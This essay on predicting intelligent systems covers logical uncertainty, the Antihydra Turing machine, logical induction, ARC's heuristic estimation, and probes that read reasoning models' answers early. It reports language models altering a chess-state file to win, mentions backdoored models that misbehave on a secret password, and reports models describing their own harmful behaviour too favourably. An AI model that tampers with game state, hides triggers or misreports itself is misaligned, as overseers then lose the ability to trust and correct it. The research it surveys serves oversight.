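The people who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have said in advance what it would play at each turn. If they could, they would have been as good at chess as Deep Blue. But they knew it would look for moves that led to a win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, describes this as an odd balance between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. He contrasts it with the unpredictability of a random number generator. If a program picks its moves at random, we cannot foresee them either, but we can be confident it will lose to any competent player.

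*Vinge's principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the claim that a less intelligent agent cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. So anyone who designs a system smarter than themselves has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do. They can still study the design to predict some consequences of running the system.

How confident can we be about the outcome? Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score on average

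1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If D is 800, this is about 0.99, so we can predict the result of a game very well from two numbers, without considering a single move. If the players are equally strong, it is 0.5, and knowing that both want to win does not help us. The aim alone was not enough for Deep Blue either. An earlier version had lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 while trying just as hard to win.

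We also have to know what the system is aiming at. If someone changed one sign in a chess engine's code so that it looked for the worst moves, it would be just as skilled at searching but would try to lose. There was little doubt about Deep Blue's aim, because programmers had written the rules by which it judged positions. A trained system's aims are harder to establish, because nobody wrote them in the code. We can infer them from its past behaviour, but several aims may fit that behaviour and lead to different results in new situations.

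Even when we know a reasoner's aim, we can predict only what that aim implies. We may know that a chess engine will try to win without knowing whether it will sacrifice its queen. This doesn't matter in chess, but Yampolskiy points out that most ways of reaching a desirable goal in the real world have unwanted side effects. We also need to know what means are available to the reasoner. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told several language models to win against a strong chess engine, and some of them tried to alter the file that recorded the position. Anyone who assumed they would play by the rules would have been wrong about how those models would try to win.

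We can make some predictions without knowing a system's aim. Yampolskiy cites the suggestion that if we found a huge alien machine that efficiently collected and distributed energy, we could guess that it served some purpose without knowing which. Energy is useful for many different aims, so a capable system with almost any of them will probably try to get some. Physical laws also rule out some outcomes. No system, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions.

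If we know that a system answers questions reliably and that it will reach an answer, we can predict that the answer will be correct. If we also know the correct answer, we can predict the system's conclusion without running it. For example, a reliable mathematical reasoner will conclude that there are infinitely many primes, however strange its proof may be. But for an open question, we can be no more certain of its conclusion than we are of the answer. If we are 99 per cent sure that Goldbach's conjecture is true, and certain that the reasoner will settle the question correctly, we should be 99 per cent sure that it will conclude the conjecture is true.

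## Assigning probabilities to results that have not been computed

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that follow from what we already know but that we have not yet computed. For example, someone who is 99 per cent sure of Goldbach's conjecture is uncertain about something that may already follow from axioms we accept. The conjecture's truth does not depend on chance, and no measurement would help to settle it.

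For example, we can revise the probability that 8,051 is prime using only arithmetic. About one number in nine is prime around that size, which gives a probability of 11 per cent. Half of all numbers are even, and 8,051 is odd, so we can double this to 22 per cent. It is not a multiple of 3, which raises the probability to 33 per cent, and ruling out 5 and 7 raises it to about 49 per cent. If we go on dividing by larger primes, we eventually find that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and the probability drops to zero.

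Mathematicians often act on such probabilities. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that many published results depended on the Riemann hypothesis while it was still unproven. The mathematicians who published them were betting that the hypothesis was true, and a proof in November 2026 showed that they were right.

### Why ordinary probability theory leaves no room for this

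In ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. So anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them. The axioms imply that 8,051 = 83 × 97, so we must assign zero probability to 8,051 being prime, even before we have done any division. Our estimates of 11, 22 and 49 per cent all violate this requirement.

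The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of personal probability, pointed out in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π can follow the theory only by computing the digit, even if this costs more than the bet is worth. Likewise, if a program is deterministic and we know its initial state, then under the theory we should assign 100 per cent to whatever it will print, but nobody can use this advice.

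If we dropped the rule without replacing it, we could not tell a sensible estimate from a foolish one. Most people would agree that, after ruling out 2, 3, 5 and 7 as factors, 49 per cent was a reasonable probability for 8,051 being prime and 99.9 per cent was not. To explain why, we need a standard that does not demand unlimited computation.

### Antihydra

The six-state machine Antihydra is a case where a simple estimate gives an overwhelming answer and nobody has a proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a derivation showing that its movements along the tape amount to this program:

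```
1. Let h be 8 and let c be 0.
2. If h is even, add 2 to c. If h is odd, subtract 1 from c.
3. If c is −1, stop.
4. Add half of h to h, rounding the half down.
   Go back to line 2.
```

The number c is twice the count of even values so far, minus the count of odd ones. The program therefore stops if odd values ever outnumber even ones by more than two to one. The machine takes 11 steps to set up the first value, and then continues like this:

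| h | Even or odd | c afterwards | Machine steps for this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | even | 2 | 47 |
| 12 | even | 4 | 111 |
| 18 | even | 6 | 250 |
| 27 | odd | 5 | 500 |
| 40 | even | 7 | 1,209 |
| 60 | even | 9 | 2,713 |

Each value of h takes the machine roughly 9/4 times as many steps as the one before. People have nevertheless followed the program through 2^38 (about 275 billion) values. Running the machine that far one step at a time would take a number of steps about 97 billion digits long.

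They can do this because the arithmetic has a partial shortcut. Whether the next t values are even or odd depends only on the last t binary digits of h. The rest of h gets multiplied by 3^t, so a program can set it aside and update it with a single multiplication. Greg Kuperberg has written code that does this repeatedly, splitting the number into smaller and smaller pieces.

The same fact suggests a way to estimate how likely Antihydra is to halt. Each of the 2^t possible endings of t binary digits produces a different pattern of evens and odds in the first t values. For example, when t = 2, starting from 4 gives even, even (4, 6), 5 gives odd, odd (5, 7), 6 gives even, odd (6, 9), and 7 gives odd, even (7, 10). So if we picked the first value at random from 2^t consecutive numbers, the first t values would be even or odd exactly like t flips of a fair coin. Antihydra always starts from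 8, but we can treat it as a typical case.

On this model, c goes up 2 or down 1 with equal probability. Let p be the probability that it ever falls one below its present level. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it goes up 2, and must then fall three levels. It has to fall them one at a time, each with probability p, so

p = 1/2 + p³/2.

This is the same as p³ − 2p + 1 = 0, or (p − 1)(p² + p − 1) = 0. One solution is p = 1, which would mean that c is certain to fall below every level. That cannot be right, because c rises by half a level per move on average and so eventually leaves any given level behind. The only other solution that is not negative is

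p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

The walk has to fall c + 1 levels to get from level c to −1, and the probability of this is p^(c+1). At the start c is 0, so someone who had not computed any values should have given Antihydra a 62 per cent probability of halting. After the six values in the table, c is 9 and the probability is already below 1 per cent. After 2^38 values, c is more than 2^37, as expected from an average rise of one half. The probability that Antihydra ever halts is then less than p^(2^37), a number with more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point. Blanchard and colleagues give a much more cautious bound of 10^−200,000,000, which corresponds to a level of only about a billion.

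### Why this is not a proof

According to Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, John Conway invented the word "probviously" for conclusions like this. Antihydra is deterministic, so its evens and odds form one fixed sequence, and the calculation assumes that this sequence will keep behaving like coin flips. It has done so for 275 billion values, but infinitely many remain, and the sequence might have a hidden tendency towards odd numbers.

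It would be enough to prove that odd values never make up more than two thirds of the total, even if the sequence differs from coin flips in other respects. Nobody knows how to prove even this limit. The values grow like a constant times (3/2)^n, and whether they are even or odd depends on the fractional parts of numbers of this form. BusyBeaverWiki links this to a long-standing unsolved problem of Kurt Mahler's about the same fractional parts.

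Such estimates can also go wrong because of how we chose the case. The five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps also follows simple arithmetic, which Brubaker describes. It starts with x = 0 and stops when x leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3. Otherwise it replaces x with (5x + 18)/3 or (5x + 22)/3, depending on the remainder. About a third of all numbers leave a remainder of 2, so we would expect it to stop after about three tries. It takes 15, and the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 290. But people know this machine because it ran longer than any other five-state machine that stops, and among so many machines, some were bound to run much longer than expected.

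People noticed Antihydra because it had not halted, so it too is a selected case. The estimate accounts for this by starting from the level that c has reached.

Similar estimates are available for other six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists several that will probviously halt, although nobody could run them long enough to see it. One machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of falling into a repeating pattern that moves along the tape. All these estimates require first finding the arithmetic a machine carries out, and *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes an AI system that does this. A language model proposes rules based on a machine's run, and another program tries to prove them in Lean. The system's discoveries make such estimates possible for more machines, but the hardest ones remain unresolved.

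### A market in unproven statements

For Antihydra, a person noticed that coin flips would make a good model. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted one procedure that would give sensible probabilities to all mathematical statements. Their 2016 paper *Logical Induction* starts from the traditional argument that people should follow the rules of probability because a bookmaker can take advantage of anyone who breaks them. If you assign 49 per cent to "8,051 is prime", a bookmaker who knows the number's factors can sell you a bet on it that is certain to lose. Finding factors takes computation, so the paper requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can take advantage of the probabilities for ever.

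Their probabilities are the share prices in the market described earlier, where a share pays a dollar if its statement is true. Each day, a program that searches for proofs adds to a public list of theorems. The traders are all the programs that can work out their orders for day n in at most some fixed power of n steps.

Each day, we can value a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if, over all days, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no trader in this class exploits it.

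The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it admits one more trader, and it limits each trader's bets to a fixed budget. It combines the traders' orders and looks for prices at which the combined orders make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the orders must change continuously as prices change. For the same reason, when people react to an announced forecast, there is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after they react.

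Several theorems about programs follow from the criterion. For example, suppose program n on a list starts with 6, squares it a number of times given by a tower of n tens, and stops. Nobody could have run program n to the end by day n. But because every program on the list halts, the price of "program n halts" on day n approaches a dollar as n grows. If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could repeatedly buy a share on one of those days, wait for the program to halt, and collect a dollar, gaining at least 10 cents each time.

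If the programs on such a list never halt, and the formal system proves this for each one, the market price of "program n halts" approaches zero. Even without these proofs, the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero for any computable function f, however fast it grows.

This also works if every program on the list is Antihydra. Suppose Antihydra never halts but no proof of this exists. The price on day n of "Antihydra halts within f(n) steps" would still approach zero, because each deadline eventually passes and traders who bet against halting are paid. The statement "Antihydra halts" has no deadline, so traders who bet against it would never be paid. Another theorem in the paper implies that this statement's price would approach some value strictly between zero and a dollar.

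Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem about sequences that look random. An example is the sequence of statements "the digit of π at position f(n) is 7", where f grows so fast that nobody can compute the digit by day n. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, and no feasible way of choosing positions in advance finds noticeably more or fewer 7s, the price of the statements approaches 10 cents. If it stayed at 8 cents, a trader could keep buying and win about one bet in ten, spending 80 cents for each dollar won. By the same theorem, if Antihydra's evens and odds are pseudo-random in this sense, the price of the statement that a remote value is even will eventually be about 50 cents.

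All these results concern the long run. We could replace the prices for the first trillion days with arbitrary numbers, and the market would still meet the criterion. So the theorems give no reason to trust the price of any given statement on any given day. The algorithm shows that the criterion can be met, but it is too slow to use for estimating how likely a real program is to print something, because it tries one list of prices after another until it finds one that is good enough.

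### Independent until shown otherwise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants methods that give good estimates for particular cases. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu noticed that mathematicians often assume two quantities are independent if they see no connection between them, and revise the estimate if somebody points one out. The Antihydra estimate and Hardy and Littlewood's formula for Goldbach's conjecture both work this way.

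The assumption can lead to false conclusions, such as that infinitely many pairs of positive cubes add up to another cube. There are about N² ways to choose two whole numbers between N and 2N (ignoring constant factors), and about one in N² of the numbers near N³ is a cube, so we should expect roughly the same number of solutions each time N doubles. But Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none. The estimate is wrong because it doesn't include the equation's algebraic structure, which rules out solutions.

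Unlike an ordinary proof, an estimate of this kind may have to change when someone offers another argument. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a *heuristic estimator*, a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns the best estimate based on those arguments. It should not be misled when someone supplies only the arguments on one side. They did not find a general procedure with all the properties they wanted.

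### The no-coincidence conjecture

A procedure for assigning probabilities to uncomputed results could work only if surprising facts usually have explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of finding that 3 makes up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10. We would expect an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

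ARC turned this idea into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which are networks of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking program V, which takes a circuit C and a piece of text π (called advice, and nothing to do with the number), runs in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the size of its input, and meets two conditions:

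- For every C that has property P, there is some π for which V outputs 1, and the length of π is at most a fixed power of the size of C.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

We can see why P would be an outrageous coincidence by treating a random circuit as a random shuffling of all the possible texts of 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2^(−n) of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

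(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

If n is 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs, and we expect 1,024 of the outputs to end in ten zeros. The chance that none do is about 10^−445.

Some circuits have property P for good reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, so its outputs never end in n zeros when its inputs do. The advice could be a note that the circuit flips every bit. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has some structure that V can check from a short description.

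This does not make the advice a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n values of those 2n bits end in n zeros, so the chance that none of them gives an output ending in n zeros is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Some such circuits will therefore have property P by chance. V has to accept those, and ARC expects that it would also have to accept some circuits of the same kind that lack P. If V had to reject every circuit without P, rather than just 99 per cent of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Few experts believe that NP = coNP, because it would mean that whenever a search through exponentially many possibilities finds nothing, there is a short proof of that result.

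### Objections to the programme

ARC's first two versions of the conjecture failed. The first was about circuits that always output 1, but V could succeed without advice by trying a few random inputs, and many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always output the same thing anyway. The second was about circuits that never output all zeros. Trying random inputs was no longer enough, but the problem with random circuits remained. The present version uses reversible circuits, which seem to avoid both problems. ARC acknowledges that some clever trick might make this version true for uninteresting reasons too, in which case it would change the wording. In 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson suggested that wide neural networks with random weights could replace the circuits if each layer applies a suitable function.

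A more basic objection is that some surprising facts may have no explanation at all. ARC says it has met researchers who think so. It replies that the argument was hard to settle while the idea was vague, and that it would like to know if the conjecture is false. It might then stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. This reply is fair, but it gives nobody a reason to change sides. The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. ARC thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of ZFC, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has property P by pure chance.

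ARC wants to explain why a trained network makes so few errors on its training data compared with a random one. But training selects the network from an enormous number of possibilities because it makes few errors, much as people picked out the five-state champion because it ran so long. Its success might therefore not need any deeper reason. ARC's later work deals with this by assuming that whoever makes the estimate also has the record of how training selected the network.

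Even if an explanation exists, people may have no way to find it. Someone could design a circuit to have property P and then disguise the design. The advice could contain the designer's secret, like the two primes behind a time-lock puzzle, but only the designer could write it. The conjecture is only that the advice exists. ARC also doesn't expect people to understand the explanations of real networks, and hopes to use them directly in calculations.

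### Averages without samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give the programme's most concrete result so far. They use a neural network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network. The usual method is to run it on many inputs and average the results.

A network with a single unit shows why calculating an average output could be easier than estimating it by running the network. Suppose the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit outputs the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If we estimated it by running the unit on 10,000 random inputs, we would typically be wrong by about 0.006, and each further decimal place would need 100 times as many inputs.

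The networks studied have L hidden layers. Each layer forms n weighted sums of the n numbers it receives, then applies a simple function, such as the one above, to each sum. A final round of weighted sums follows the last hidden layer. The weights are random and untrained, but the estimate is still about one particular network and depends on its actual weights.

The method describes the numbers in each layer by their *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants measure how pairs of numbers vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the cumulants layer by layer, ignoring those above some order K. This amounts to assuming that the numbers in a layer have no connections beyond those the algorithm tracks. The mean squared error is proportional to 1/n^K for large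 width n, so the method works best on wide networks.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the function applied in each layer is a polynomial, and that ε² is at most proportional to 1/n².

Wu and colleagues tested the method with the more common function that replaces negative numbers with 0. For networks of width 256, they used about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions of the method had an error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, versions with K of 4 or more did worse than sampling. The present code spends most of its running time on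 operations these comparisons don't count, which Wu and colleagues think better programming could fix.

The main restriction is that the weights must be random. Training gives them structure, and the method then has no good guarantees. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They think this may be because the network stopped being random as it learned. They suggest treating trained weights as part structure and part noise, but leave this for later work.

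They also conjecture that some such calculation can match any method of estimation, given the record of how the weights were chosen. They call this bold because it implies that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the networks' strategies, without having them play. Elo ratings also predict such results, but they are calculated from the results of many games.

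### Outputs too rare to sample

Sampling is especially poor at estimating the chance of something rare. If an output has probability q and we try N random inputs, the typical error of our estimate, as a fraction of q, is about

1/√(Nq).

When q is less than 1/N, this is more than 1, so we would do better to guess zero than to sample. But guessing zero may be dangerous, because a system might do something disastrous once in a million runs, and 10,000 tests would probably not reveal it.

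Wu and colleagues tested their method on this problem by making the last layer output 1 if a number was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of going above 3. The method used about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs. It estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, or less than two in a million, with a relative error below 30 per cent. It beat all the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

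In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton fed random tokens to small trained language models and estimated how often a given unlikely token would be the model's top prediction. One of their methods splits the model's final internal numbers into two parts and assumes the parts are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs provide more than four billion combinations.

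The most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Calculating from the model's internal numbers was less accurate in these tests, but both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling works only if the search can find suitable inputs, and if a program misbehaves only when it reads a secret password, the search has no clues that lead to it. ARC is more interested in calculating from the internal numbers because this does not require an example of the bad input.

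## How far present reasoning models can be predicted before they reason

A reasoning model writes text before it answers, and we can treat writing that text as running a program. We can then ask how much of the answer is predictable from the model's internal state after it has read the question but before it writes anything. By then, its layers have turned the question into thousands of numbers, called *activations*. If a simple formula could convert these numbers into the eventual answer, anyone able to look inside the model could skip the reasoning.

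### Answers that are there at the start

Researchers look for such formulas by training *probes*, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input and predict something about its output. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used one of the simplest kinds. They gave five small language models four types of yes-or-no question, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. From 500 training questions of each type, they computed

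w = (average activations when the final answer was "yes") − (average activations when it was "no").

For a new question, the probe's score measures how closely the activations point in the direction of w.

The usual measure for such scores is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run that ended in "yes" than to a randomly chosen run that ended in "no". Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

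On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, the probes' AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. It was at least 0.993 on whether an action is socially acceptable, between 0.81 and 0.96 on whether a statement about sport is plausible, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles, such as working out the order of books on a shelf. The probes were predicting the models' answers, including wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B got about one in eight of the anachronism questions wrong, so a probe that detected only real anachronisms could hardly have reached the AUC of 0.999 recorded for that model.

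The probes predicted answers best on the types of question where reasoning improved the models' accuracy least. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 87.4 to 87.8 per cent on the anachronism questions, but from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent on the logic puzzles. Cox and colleagues also took questions the models had answered correctly, replaced the reasoning with three dots and made the models answer immediately. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question type, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed.

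An answer that is present before a model starts reasoning can still change as it reasons. When Cox and colleagues inserted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model they tested changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

To test whether the direction w influences the answer or is only correlated with it, they also added multiples of w to the activations at every token after the question. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one example, the altered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and so reached the wrong conclusion. In others, it stated true facts and then gave an answer that did not follow from them. But the experiment also changed the activations at the final answer, so some of the effect may come from there and not from the starting state.

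These five models reason because the prompt tells them to. Developers also train some models to write long reasoning, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Cox and colleagues tested one of these, GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was still above 0.9 on the anachronism questions, but on the rest it was considerably lower than for the other models, and adding w changed hardly any answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that this kind of training moves more of the computation into the written text, though one model is not enough to establish this.

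### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answer through whole runs of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science.

Three methods were used to predict the final answer at each stage of a run. The first was a trained probe that combined the activations from all the tokens so far. (Probes that used one token at a time did little better than chance.) The second cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option. The third had another language model read the text so far and identify which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

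On the recall questions, the probe and the forced choice predicted the final answer well from the first steps, long before the outside reader could. In 215 of 522 runs by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. In one, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

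On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch between the activations and the text by comparing how the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed during a run. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations on hard questions too.

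Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, the probe was less accurate at the start of reasoning for smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, and near chance for the smallest.

A probe can also be highly confident in a wrong answer during a run. Boppana and colleagues describe a model answering a question about the output of a line of Python code. The probe reached 90 per cent confidence in one option, which was correct for Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to a different answer.

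### The point where the answer stops changing

If the answer is not present at the start, it must appear during the run. To find where, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the *commitment boundary*. They tested three reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

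The answer usually appears quite suddenly. Every run has a largest rise in confidence, so the existence of one doesn't show this by itself. But for gpt-oss-20b on one of the mathematics sets, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In all the runs analysed, confidence after the boundary stayed closer to its final level than to its starting level.

For Gemma 4 26B, the boundary came after an average of 13 to 23 per cent of the text, depending on the set of questions. For gpt-oss-20b, it came after 43 to 68 per cent. Scalena and colleagues conclude that its position depends more on the model family than on difficulty, which seems to conflict with the findings on DeepSeek-R1. However, they left out every run whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This removed many of the cases in which the answer would have been present from the start, so their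 results are weak evidence of how easy and hard questions differ.

Before the boundary, a model may become confident in one or more answers other than its final one. For gpt-oss-20b, runs that did this averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. Separate runs on the same problem tended to pass through the same provisional answers, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who has seen one run can partly predict the provisional answers in another.

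The text after the boundary often contains doubts and further checks, but these seldom change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this on competition problems using gpt-oss-20b. When they altered a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning after the boundary, 95 per cent of the answers stayed the same. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and removed the text after it, 61 per cent did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the removed text might have corrected the errors.

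### Whether an early answer is a shortcut

If a model can answer a question without writing out its reasoning, as on most of the anachronism questions, it must have worked out the answer while reading the question. A probe that finds the right answer in the activations before the model writes anything has then skipped only steps that the model did not need. Predicting the answer when the model does need to write out its reasoning would be more impressive, but the probes do worst on those questions.

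Probes still do better than chance on some of these questions, but they could be detecting an answer the model leans towards before it reasons, such as "yes". If the final answer usually matches this leaning, a probe that detects the leaning will often predict the answer.

A failed probe does not show that the reasoning was necessary. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 2 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's correct answers to logic puzzles, and reasoning did not improve its accuracy on them. Yet the probe's AUC was only 0.688. The answers seem to have been available without the reasoning text, in a form that a single direction could not capture. These results therefore show only that simple probes have not found a shortcut, and leave open whether hard runs are computationally irreducible.

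We can also use a probe during a run to stop the reasoning once the answer seems clear. On the recall questions, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, which saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. On the science questions, stopping at 80 per cent confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. But we still have to run the model for about a third or a half of the usual length, and the definitions of irreducibility ignore constant factors like these.

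There are two more reasons to be cautious about high scores. Training the probes required activations and answers from hundreds or thousands of finished runs on similar questions. The probes that named an answer also chose from only two or four options, which is much easier than predicting a proof or an essay.

### Predicting success after four tokens

Whether a model's answer will be right may be easier to predict than the answer itself. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict correctness on 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems, using two models with about 8 billion parameters each. The probes' AUC was 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. Predictions from text length and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached 0.59 at best after eight tokens.

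Much of this success may come from telling easy problems from hard ones. Qwen3-8B, the model in the experiment, solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. Given these rates, knowing only a problem's group is enough to predict success with an AUC of about 0.77. That knowledge doesn't help within a group, yet the probe's AUC after four tokens was still 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. The probe therefore detected more than the group, though this could include finer differences in difficulty.

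The probe's accuracy fell overall as the model wrote more, but it stayed nearly constant within each difficulty group. David explains the overall fall as a selection effect. Runs on easy problems finish early, so the runs still going after 256 tokens are mostly on hard problems, where success is harder to predict at any stage. Anyone who compares short runs with long ones can likewise mistake an effect of difficulty for an effect of length.

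David stopped all runs at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Of the 1,500 runs, 566 reached that limit, many of them presumably before giving an answer. The probe may therefore have been partly predicting which runs would finish in time.

### Predicting reruns and altered questions

Operators usually let a model choose its tokens partly at random, and rounding can make runs diverge even without this randomness. Someone who has seen one run may therefore want to know how often the model would give the same answer again, or whether its answer would change if part of the question were missing.

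Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, ran a reasoning model ten times on each question, and ten more times with each part of the question removed. They then trained a copy of the model to read one finished run and forecast the results of the others. For comparison, they had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two far larger models without this training, make forecasts from the same texts.

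They graded the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put all cases in the right order and 0 if there is no relation. When the reasoning model was Qwen3.5-2B, the results were:

| Forecaster | Effect of removing part of the question | Chance of repeating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy | 0.653 | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.417 | 0.224 |

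The trained copy did much better than the larger models on repetition, while using less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. A forecaster can evidently learn patterns from many runs of the same model that reading the text as ordinary English would miss.

Levy and colleagues also tested what information the forecaster needs, using a different reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. For forecasts of how consistent the answers would be across repeated runs, the correlation was 0.568 with the question, reasoning and answer, 0.316 without the reasoning, and 0.348 with only the question. The question alone therefore gives some idea of this consistency, but a finished run gives a better one. For forecasts of the effect of removing part of the question, leaving out the reasoning lowered the correlation only from 0.723 to 0.714. This does not support their claim that removing the reasoning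 substantially hurts both kinds of forecast.

The forecasters did not transfer well to new kinds of question. Levy and colleagues trained them on two of three question sets (Wikipedia facts, logic, and mathematical word problems) and tested them on the third. For repetition, the correlation was 0.242 at best, and 0.005 when the new set was logic. More training on the new set raised it to 0.539 for Wikipedia facts, 0.438 for logic and 0.193 for word problems. A forecaster therefore needs many runs on questions like the ones it will be used on.

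### Asking a model about itself

Asking the model what it will do would take much less computation. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested such self-predictions with 12 models on nine evaluations of behaviour, such as lying under pressure or favouring some demographic groups. In one, a user pushes back against a correct answer, and the researchers measured how often the model gave in on each academic subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

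When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour were almost useless, with an average correlation of 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in on any subject. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the average to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's own behaviour about equally well (0.28). The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted it much better (0.53).

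The models therefore seem to describe a typical AI system when asked about themselves, but too favourably. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general. The newest and largest models in the study were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour than the smaller ones.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour made it better at predicting that kind of behaviour, but also changed the behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before training. Like a public forecast that affects the event it predicts, such a prediction has to remain correct after it has had its effect.

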